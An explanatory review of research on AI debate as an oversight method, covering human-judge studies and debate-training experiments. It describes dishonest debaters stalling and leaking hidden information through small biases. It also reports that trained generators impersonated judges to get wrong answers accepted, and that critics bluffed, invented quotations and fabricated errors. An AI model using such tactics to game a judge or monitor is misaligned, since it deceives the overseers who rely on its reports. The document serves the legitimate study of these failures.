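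In the debate about the online shop, B had to make three choices to reach the flaw, first the subclaim about clearing the cache, then the nightly import, then the early stop on line 88. Suppose a coin toss decides who makes each choice, and whenever A wins, A returns to the question of whether the cache started out with the right prices. If this puts B back at the beginning, B needs to win three tosses in a row, which takes 14 tosses on average. If the flaw were ten choices deep, B would need an average of 2,046 tosses.

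The February 2020 rules limited the number of rounds, which would stop an endless loop. But when the rounds run out, the judge has to decide whichever claim is then under discussion, and a dishonest debater can make sure that claim is not the crux.

A dishonest debater could also stall to exploit a rule that Irving and colleagues suggested for questions too hard to settle. Under this rule, a debater could claim that a question would take more than, say, 100 steps to settle, and prove it by holding out that long against an opponent trying to win quickly. If the rules allowed looping, a dishonest debater could use it to pass this test on an easy question.

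Barnes and Christiano's solution is that a debater must give up a small part of its score to decide where the debate goes next. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this.

- If neither is willing, the debate ends.
- If one is willing, it chooses.
- If both are willing, a random draw decides which of them chooses.

A debater that expects to lose anyway now has a reason to stop, because each further loop adds to its losses. A small penalty may not be enough, though. Suppose each debater loses 0.05 points per choice, and A would lose one point if the debate reached line 88. If delaying let A escape that loss, it would be worthwhile for up to 20 choices. A larger penalty would discourage this, but it could also deter honest challenges, because B would lose points too. Even at 0.05 points per choice, B would lose half a point reaching a flaw ten choices deep without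 any interference from A.

### Accurate claims with another purpose

Even if the judge checks the right step and reaches the right verdict, a debater may have influenced what else the judge learned. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that the bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also hints that the owner neglected its maintenance. The debate isn't designed to test whether the owner was negligent, because the judge wasn't asked to decide that.

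Mutual information measures the effect in bits. It is the average amount by which what the judge sees of the debate could reduce uncertainty about the hidden question, beyond what the original question already revealed. If neglect is as likely as not, learning for certain whether it happened provides one bit. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not neglect happened provides zero bits.

Holland and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a marked entry in a list, but the bridge example also works. Suppose an inspection report lists four defects, any one of which proves that the bridge is unsafe. If the owner neglected maintenance, three of the four defects point to neglect; otherwise, only one does. A debater that cites a defect at random still gives the judge a clue about neglect. A judge who knew these proportions and started out 50% sure of neglect would end up either 75% or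 25% sure, gaining 0.19 bits of information on average.

Now suppose the debater knows whether there was neglect and is three times as likely to cite any defect that points to the truth about it. A judge who knew the debater chose defects this way would become 90% sure whether there was neglect, a gain of 0.53 bits. Either way, the debater has proved that the bridge is unsafe, and each defect it cites is real.

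### Small biases over many rounds

Holland and colleagues apply this measure to the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate, in which debater B can challenge any probability that debater A reports. A raises every reported probability by a small amount, Δ, if the hidden claim is true and lowers it by Δ if the claim is false. The information this reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until what the judge sees contains a sizeable share of what there is to learn about the claim.

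A can do this without hurting its chances if the bias is below 1/(16d), where d is 150 times K and K measures how much small errors can add up. If K is 1, the limit is 1/24 of a percentage point, and B challenges a report when it differs from B's own estimate by 1/3 of a percentage point. A bias below that limit leaves A's probability of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the underlying calculation supports A's claim.

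With a bias that small, however, Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million rounds. No human judge would read a record that long, and the protocol is partly meant to spare people from having to. The risk is greater if another AI system reads the full record, or if a developer reuses it or keeps it for auditing. Holland and colleagues recommend assessing both whether the verdicts are right and what such records disclose.

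A successful challenge might not prevent the disclosure. A's unbiased estimates are averages over a fixed number of samples, so they can take only certain values. Adding Δ usually produces different values from subtracting it, so the exact figure under dispute can completely reveal the hidden answer.

Holland and colleagues' measure does not capture every way of influencing a judge. A debater that always hinted at neglect, regardless of the facts, might badly mislead the judge, but its hints would carry no information about whether neglect had occurred. They mention an alternative measure, based on how close the judge's beliefs come to a target the debater has chosen. Their theorems use the first measure, so they apply more to covert disclosure than to deception.

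### Checking for a persistent lean

Holland and colleagues propose letting B challenge A's last W reports together. The judge estimates the right probability for each of those steps and checks whether A's errors tend to go in the same direction, since a constant bias adds up while random errors largely cancel out.

This detects a bias of at least 1/(d√W). A debater with such a bias would win at most one time in 150, while an honest debater defending a true claim would still win at least 60% of the time. The judge would have to check 256 rounds to detect a bias at the 1/(16d) limit, and 1,024 rounds to detect half that bias.

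With K = 1, the judge would have to make about 11 billion ratings to check a challenge covering 256 steps that depend on human judgement, compared with about 20 million for a single step. The number of ratings therefore rises faster than the number of rounds.

A debater could also avoid the check by alternating the direction of its bias. It could raise its reports in odd rounds and lower them in even rounds when the hidden claim was true, and do the reverse when the claim was false. The errors would cancel out over the window, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the hidden answer. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied and does not make the record confidential.

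Holland and colleagues' work is theoretical, and they did not run an experiment on language models. They also assume that the debater has some reason to reveal the hidden answer. A reward for winning is not enough, because the debater receives the same reward whatever else the judge learns.

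## What human judges miss when the deciding evidence is hidden

The theorems about how little a judge needs to read assume that an honest debater will always point to the right place. Several research teams have tested how well this works with human judges by giving the debaters a text that the judge cannot read or can only skim. The judge depends on the debaters for evidence, as the programmer with ten minutes to spare depended on debater B for line 88.

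Most of these experiments use QuALITY, the question set Guan and Hou later used to train their small models. Its passages are mostly obscure science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, so judges rarely know the answers beforehand. One debater defends the right answer and the other defends the most tempting wrong one.

### Short arguments about a story the judge can skim

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to argue for one answer to each question in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. Writers defending the right answer earned 10 cents for each judge who chose it, while those defending a wrong answer earned 50 cents.

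The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. They saw the story alone, with quotations, or with quotations and arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions, so quotations improved accuracy but adding arguments did not improve it further.

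The two arguments in that study did not respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a counter-argument for each side. It gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. With only the story and the quotations, these judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time, chose wrongly 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they chose correctly 72.2% of the time and wrongly 20.7%. When the researchers paid more for abstaining, judges answered wrongly about 13% of the time with or without the arguments. The arguments made no statistically significant difference in any of these comparisons.

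One exchange from this study shows how an accurate quotation can mislead. The question was about an alien ship's main concern, and the right answer was delivering its passengers to its masters unharmed. The wrong answer added that the masters were bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest writer explained that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, and nothing in the quoted line rules out that the masters are bounty hunters. A different line makes that much less plausible: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." Neither opening argument included this line, and the judge saw it only because another writer quoted it in a counter-argument.

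These two studies are weak evidence against debate in general. Each side spoke once or twice, and the judges could search the story themselves, so they needed the debaters less and there was less the debaters could hide.

### Judges who never see the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges. Their debaters, mostly members of New York University's debating team, could quote up to 250 characters in each turn, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that nobody could pass off an invented one. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference. On average, they saw only 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

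The same team also tried GPT-4 in place of human debaters and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. They did better when the model defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because its clumsy lies were easy to spot.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive. After several weeks of practice, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

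The researchers also varied how many drafts the model could choose from, using an AI judge instead of human ones. When the model had more drafts to choose from, the judge was more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. This suggests that extra persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one when an opponent was present, at least for the numbers of drafts tested.

### How the deciding passage stayed hidden

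Both teams reviewed the sessions in which judges chose wrongly and recorded the causes. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts that each cause contributed to. A verdict can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of a wrong verdict | Debates, human debaters | Consultancies, human consultants | Debates, GPT-4 Turbo | Consultancies, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
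| Dishonest consultant kept key evidence from the judge | – | 52% | – | 74% |
| Honest side left out important evidence or chose poor quotations | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent properly | 21% | – | 26% | – |
| Judge overlooked a clear point or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |

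Dishonest consultants won mainly by quoting selectively. They showed passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that would disprove it. Every quotation was real, so judges could not detect the deception by checking quotations.

In debates, the dishonest side could not hide a passage from the judge on its own, because its opponent had read the same story. The passage stayed hidden when the honest debater failed to use it. In the GPT-4 Turbo debates, the honest debater often left out a line that clearly proved the right answer or disproved something the opponent had said. Sometimes it used later rounds to repeat quotations it had already given. In about a quarter of the wrong verdicts in these debates, the right answer was also hard to demonstrate with quotations.

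Combining these shares with the overall error rates gives an estimate of how much an opponent helps. If half the consultants were dishonest, as the researchers intended, then withheld evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about 27% of the dishonest consultancies with human consultants and 33% with GPT-4 Turbo. In debates, evidence that the honest side omitted or used badly contributed to a wrong verdict about 7% or 8% of the time. Having an opponent removed most of the danger of selective quotation, but all these debaters had a text short enough to read in full. An honest debater who had to search forty files or a thousand scientific papers would probably miss more.

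### Asking questions and deciding when to stop

A judge who suspects that something is missing can ask for it. Michael and colleagues let judges write to the debaters before every round, and careful questioning sometimes drew the truth out of a dishonest consultant. When questioning turned up no contrary evidence, the judge had little way of telling whether the consultant was hiding it or was honest and had none.

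*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* directly tested whether asking questions helps judges. Some judges read a finished debate, while others could question the debaters between rounds. The two groups were equally accurate. This surprised the researchers, because questions let judges direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

A likely explanation for the result is that a judge who has not read the story does not know which question would bring out the crux, while the opponent does and can raise the point without being asked. Evasion of the kind that troubled the physics debates does not seem to explain it, because an honest debater's failure to answer the judge contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts in debates.

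Letting judges choose when to stop created a different problem, because some stopped too early. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge stopped after one round. Both sides wrote their opening statements at the same time, so these judges had read two arguments that did not respond to each other. A similar format had failed in the first study by Parrish and colleagues. In another 8%, judges changed their minds and stopped before either debater could answer their new reasoning.

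A dishonest debater could exploit this habit by putting a striking but easily refuted claim in its opening statement. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind, or rewarding accuracy more heavily. The GPT-4 Turbo debates always lasted three rounds, which prevented early stopping but did not make the honest debater use the extra rounds well.

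### Volume, and persuasion without an opponent

A debater can also make the deciding evidence harder to notice by adding other material. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, the share of judges who chose an answer rose by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words in its argument, and by 4.2 points for every extra quotation. Right and wrong answers had arguments of similar length, so length did not indicate which answer was right. But the writers chose how much to write, and the longer arguments may have been better in other ways. After a trial round of the two-turn study, several judges told Parrish and colleagues that they had favoured the answer with more detail.

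*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models argue when nobody opposes them. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

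The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points.

Much of the advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI models wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Because length and speed changed together, we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

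Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

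This is a useful measure of plain advocacy, because the researchers told the models to persuade by providing information. It does not show how often such a model would win a debate while defending a false answer. Policy proposals have no agreed right answer, the listeners reported their opinions instead of judging a debate, and no opponent challenged false claims. An opponent with the same abilities could write just as much and point out the falsehoods that listeners missed.

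An opponent would not make the judge read faster, though. If each debater made 37 claims, the judge would have 74 to consider, and the crux might be only one of them. Word limits are the obvious remedy. Arguments in the GPT-4 Turbo debates were limited to 150 words each, so those results are weak evidence of how unrestricted volume would affect a human judge.

### Debates without a source to quote

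Judges in the QuALITY studies could at least trust a highlighted quotation. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* warns that without one, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, come closer to that situation because the judges had no source text or checked quotations. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments, each writing three statements of up to 100 words.

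The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten subjects they expected to be unfamiliar to most people. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned them and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided they were not viable. The honest debater mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest one replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had heard of Concorde could settle the matter at once, but the rest had only one debater's word against the other's.

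The experiment used 507 people, none of whom could look anything up. Each first said which of two general claims was true, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people who answered this correctly and incorrectly. Each person then chose between two specific statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. In one version, the final question was about a related matter the debate had not covered.

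| | Debate | Debate, then a related question | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 92 | 89 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 50.6% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 12.4% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before and after (out of 100) | 58 and 68 | 53 and 57 | 57 and 73 |

With debate, nearly five times as many judgements changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and the effect on accuracy was statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from people who started with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. The smaller gain on related questions could easily be due to chance. Consultancy changed about as many judgements in each direction, but it raised confidence more than debate did.

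After a debate, the 92 judges were still only 57.6% accurate. With a sample that small, this result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing at random. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance, and the debate group started from a lower score. The study is better evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs than that untrained people can judge debates reliably.

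The lower accuracy does not show how much checked quotations help, because too much else differed from the QuALITY studies. These judges each saw only one debate, had no training, and brought beliefs about the real world with them. Also, no experts verified the statements.

Combining verdicts helped a little. When the researchers sorted individual judgements into 72 groups of three, the majority vote was right 62.5% of the time after debate, up from 43.1% before. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65.3%. In a separate test, people read the debate and then discussed it in small groups, but their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion with two AI models raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant.

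### Can AI judges stand in for people?

In the same study, the researchers gave the debates to weaker AI models, with very different results. When they did not assign the models any beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, the only significant gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o changed little. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. All three small open models got worse, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

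Most of these models still ended with higher scores than people because their training had already given them many of the facts. The debate could therefore correct fewer of their answers, and a dishonest debater had more right answers to overturn.

To make the comparison closer, the researchers instructed models to hold a right or wrong general belief. When assigned a wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after, whereas mistaken people had more than doubled their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason. A model that kept its wrong answer may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognize a good argument.

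In panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from different models, but those judges also had different invented personalities, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

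A developer therefore cannot assume that if a protocol works with an AI judge, it will also work with people, or the reverse. Even two AI judges can react to the same debate in opposite ways. These differences matter most when an AI judge supplies the training reward.

### How reliable judges need to be

Barnes called for well-trained judges and high reliability, and her team aimed for verdicts that were right more than 90% of the time. None of the averages above for human judges reaches 90%, although Michael and colleagues estimate that flawed questions limited the highest possible score in their study to about 92.5%.

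Their results suggest that the choice of judge matters a great deal. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. The researchers identified these judges from their results, so some may only have been lucky. The training and screening in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* may have helped too, though nobody compared those judges with untrained ones.

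Developers could also combine several verdicts or discard doubtful ones. In the GPT-4 Turbo debates, pooling six judges' verdicts and giving more weight to the confident verdicts raised accuracy to as much as 98%. Discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence instead raised accuracy to 94%, but left only 65% of the questions with an answer.

A judge's confidence is not always a good guide to accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. In the October 2026 study, keeping only verdicts given with confidence of 85 or more raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts.

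### Debaters with little practice at hiding

These studies give a lower bound on how well a dishonest debater can do. Researchers usually assigned the sides, and no debater had trained over thousands of rounds to hide a crux. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. GPT-4 Turbo often conceded when it had to defend a wrong answer, probably because its developers had trained it to be honest. The researchers had to adjust their prompts and questions to make it concede less often.

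The honest debaters could also improve, since they left out or misused important evidence in roughly half to two-thirds of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Judges would become more accurate if practice mainly taught honest debaters to find the right passage, but less accurate if it mainly taught their opponents to draw attention away from it. Picking the best of 16 drafts favoured the honest side, but the choice was limited to arguments GPT-4 Turbo could already write.

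## What debaters learn when trained against an AI judge

Training gives a model practice at debating, which the debaters judged by humans lacked. Experiments up to August 2026 show which tricks models discover through training without being asked to use them.

In an early success, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. The model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training moved it towards the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, partly because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. After debate training, the judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher.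 Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such gain.

Those debaters had assigned sides and wrote their speeches at the same time. In later experiments, one model proposed its own answer and a critic could reply. Judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, became much more visible in these experiments.

### Baseless critiques and a late reversal

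Kenton and colleagues compare their 2026 training study with a smaller experiment from July 2026. In the smaller experiment, one copy of Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, acted as solver and another as critic. The weaker Llama 3.1 8B acted as judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. In the two-turn version, the solver proposed a solution and the critic replied once. The four-turn version added a reply from the solver and a final statement from the critic.

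The generator's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate did better than training the generator alone against the judge, but worse than rewarding the generator for correct answers. After the first 50 steps of the four-turn run, however, the judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic learned to attack every solution harshly, whether or not it had found a mistake. For instance, it wrote that a solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". In the four-turn version, it also learned to call a solution correct in its opening critique and then "INCORRECT" in its final statement. The early agreement gave the generator nothing to rebut and may have made the critic seem fair-minded.

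The researchers blamed two features of the game. The critic received a higher reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and it always had the last word. They suggested penalising critiques that the generator could expose as baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

The generator probably improved even as its judge got worse because training compared each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. The generator attempted each problem eight times. Suppose half the attempts are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The average is 70%, so a right solution earns 20 points more than average. If the critic's attacks lower these rates to 45% and 5%, the average falls to 25%, but a right solution keeps the same 20-point advantage. The generator stops learning only when the judge accepts right and wrong solutions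 equally often.

The evidence is thin because the comparison used one random seed and one set of problems. The researchers also spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on the prompts for the generator trained alone. However, the critic behaved the same way, only more gradually, when a third copy of Qwen3-30B acted as judge. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so the trick does not depend on a very weak judge.

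### A generator that writes its own verdict

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind was larger. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both generator and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition with numerical answers. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

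The judge only had to decide whether the generator's final answer was right. The researchers knew the true answers but used them just to measure progress, except in one run where the true answers served as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Number of runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, with no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

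Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the one-player baseline's. They admit this is too confident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Without a critic, the generator's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This difference matters more than the gain of two points, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training before accuracy falls.

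Kenton and colleagues track judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those along with 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its verdict is correct 75 times, but its MCC is only 0.19 because it accepts almost every answer. The MCC fell steadily when the generator trained alone and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

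The lone generator learned to win by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also wrote with great authority, skipped steps and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

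In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the rest? The generator answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain. It assumed that letter 9 always came next. It then wrote a review as the critic ("Bob can't find flaws"), added approval from an imaginary judge and concluded "Easy win". The real judge accepted the answer.

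The right answer is 704, and a critic could have explained why in two sentences. The secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive after lunch, when some of the others are already done. So if k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, not one.

### What the critic learned

When the generator trained against a critic, its later solutions no longer contained these impersonations, although it still took shortcuts. The critic learned two main approaches. One was to point out steps the generator had skipped or claims it had not justified, which the judge found convincing. The other was to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. Quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

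Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. This happened whether its prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against them. The instruction to be honest had no lasting effect when the reward favoured something else.

In one debate, the generator had to find the smallest possible value of a product. It found a lower limit for a related sum and assumed that the sum could reach that limit. The critic explained in under 100 words why it could not, and the judge ruled correctly. In another debate, the generator correctly solved a logarithm problem, but the critic accused it of contradicting itself. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the accusation. In both debates, the critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its prompt,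 so the judge could tell the real error from the invented one only by doing the mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie if the result is a better generator, because after training they use only the generator's opening solution. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who must make the best case whatever the facts. They were still disappointed by the transcripts, in which the critic raised real objections but also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

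Weakening the judge made the critic's behaviour much worse. The researchers turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve a problem for itself. The judge was then easily swayed, and the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. Nearly all of its valid objections were about copying mistakes.

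A false quotation should be one of the easier tricks to prevent. In the earlier human debates about short stories, software marked genuine quotations for the judge, and a program could do the same for quotations from a mathematical solution. That program would not catch a false claim about what the question meant.

### When instructions to deceive wear off

Kenton and colleagues also told some generators to deceive the judge with a wrong answer and a well-hidden mistake. At first the model did so, though it sometimes revealed the instruction, as in the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as that of a generator with the usual prompt. The researchers suspect that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way to win.

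The critic received a similar instruction, to make the judge reach the wrong verdict. With the weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. The difference from the generator makes sense because a right answer helped the generator win, while an honest report that the answer was right would have lost the critic votes.

These results provide little evidence about a model that has acquired a lasting tendency to deceive, because the instruction was only in the prompt. The researchers call this a relatively mild test.

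### What word limits fix and what they cost

The debates stayed balanced only because the critic had to be brief. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the judge favoured long critiques, and the critic's grew longer until it won on almost every problem. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects every solution, the generator receives the same reward for right and wrong answers, so it can't learn from the reward.

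Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the generator's solution or either side's hidden reasoning, so the critic could still think at length before writing. Training was similar at all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy remained stable.

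The word limit prevents the critic from exploiting one of the judge's weaknesses, but the critic can still be dishonest because a false accusation takes no more words than a true one. All the bluffs made to the weakened judge came from a critic with a word limit.

The length limit makes it harder to raise objections that need space. In the online shop's code change, a critic could explain the fault in the nightly import in one sentence about lines 88 and 93. A fault in how five files interact might take a page to explain. If the critic cannot explain such faults within the limit, the generator is not penalised for them, and training may gradually favour them. The accuracy figures from Kenton and colleagues might not reveal this problem, because competition problems have short answers and fairly compact solutions.

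They also tried two remedies that needed no critic. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, but the generator learned to hack this judge even faster. In the other, the generator had to write short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell quickly.

### Who has the last word

A critic that replies to a finished solution has an advantage even if it gets no extra words, because it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write something that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this, since it forces the generator to present an overwhelmingly convincing case. However, the generator cannot reply if the critic bluffs.

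Letting the generator rebut the critique made no difference with the ordinary judge but helped considerably with the weakened one. The weakened judge's verdicts matched the truth more closely, and the generator became nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

In its rebuttals, the generator also used capital letters and bold type and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics once it had both sides' arguments. The generator had a rebuttal in the Qwen experiment too, but the critic spoke again afterwards and saved its attack for that turn. Letting the generator reply is therefore not enough if the critic can wait to attack until after the reply.

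### Does debate cause judge hacking or prevent it?

The Qwen experiment seems to show that debate makes judge hacking worse, while the Google DeepMind experiment shows that debate reduces it. The two experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Qwen experiment | Google DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly ones that the model could already solve | Harder ones, with more room to improve |
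| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voting eight times |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, except in the runs with a rebuttal |
| Longest critique | 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Judge's verdicts during training | Rejected more and more right solutions | Stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difference in problems. They think the other team had to restrict the Qwen model's reasoning because it had nearly mastered its problems. But the difference in length is probably more important. When Kenton and colleagues removed their own word limits, their critic also came to dominate the game, on hard problems and with a capable judge.

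Turn order cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also had the last word in Google DeepMind's main runs. The judge's strength matters too, since weakening the judge made the same critic bluff habitually. No experiment has yet changed these conditions one at a time across both setups.

The two findings also use different baselines. The Qwen judge ended up worse than it was at the start, while Google DeepMind's judge did better than it would have without a critic. Both can be true, because a critic stops the generator from fooling the judge but also gets its own chance to fool the judge.

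The direction of the judge's errors also changes, because a generator trained alone learns to get wrong answers accepted, while an unrestrained critic gets right answers rejected. Rejecting right answers does less harm as long as they still fare better than wrong ones, as they apparently did in the Qwen experiment. In Google DeepMind's runs without word limits, right answers did not fare well enough to prevent a collapse.

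Barnes and colleagues worried that debate training might go round in circles, with each side forever adapting to the other. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence against this when they had generators from one stage of training face critics from slightly earlier and later stages. Both sides improved at first, but after about 40% of the training their win rates were fairly steady, with no clear cycles. Their game was simpler than the one Barnes and colleagues had in mind, since it did not include questions to saved copies of a debater.

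### Does the critic have to be trained?

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used a fixed critic while the generator learned. This worked no better than having no critic, and they concluded that the critic and generator must train together. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies scalable oversight, reached almost the opposite result in 2026 with a method that imitates training without changing any model.

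For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 52,000 texts per problem and cost about $500. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers then calculated the effect of best-of-n selection, in which each side draws several of its texts at random and uses the one that does best with the judge.

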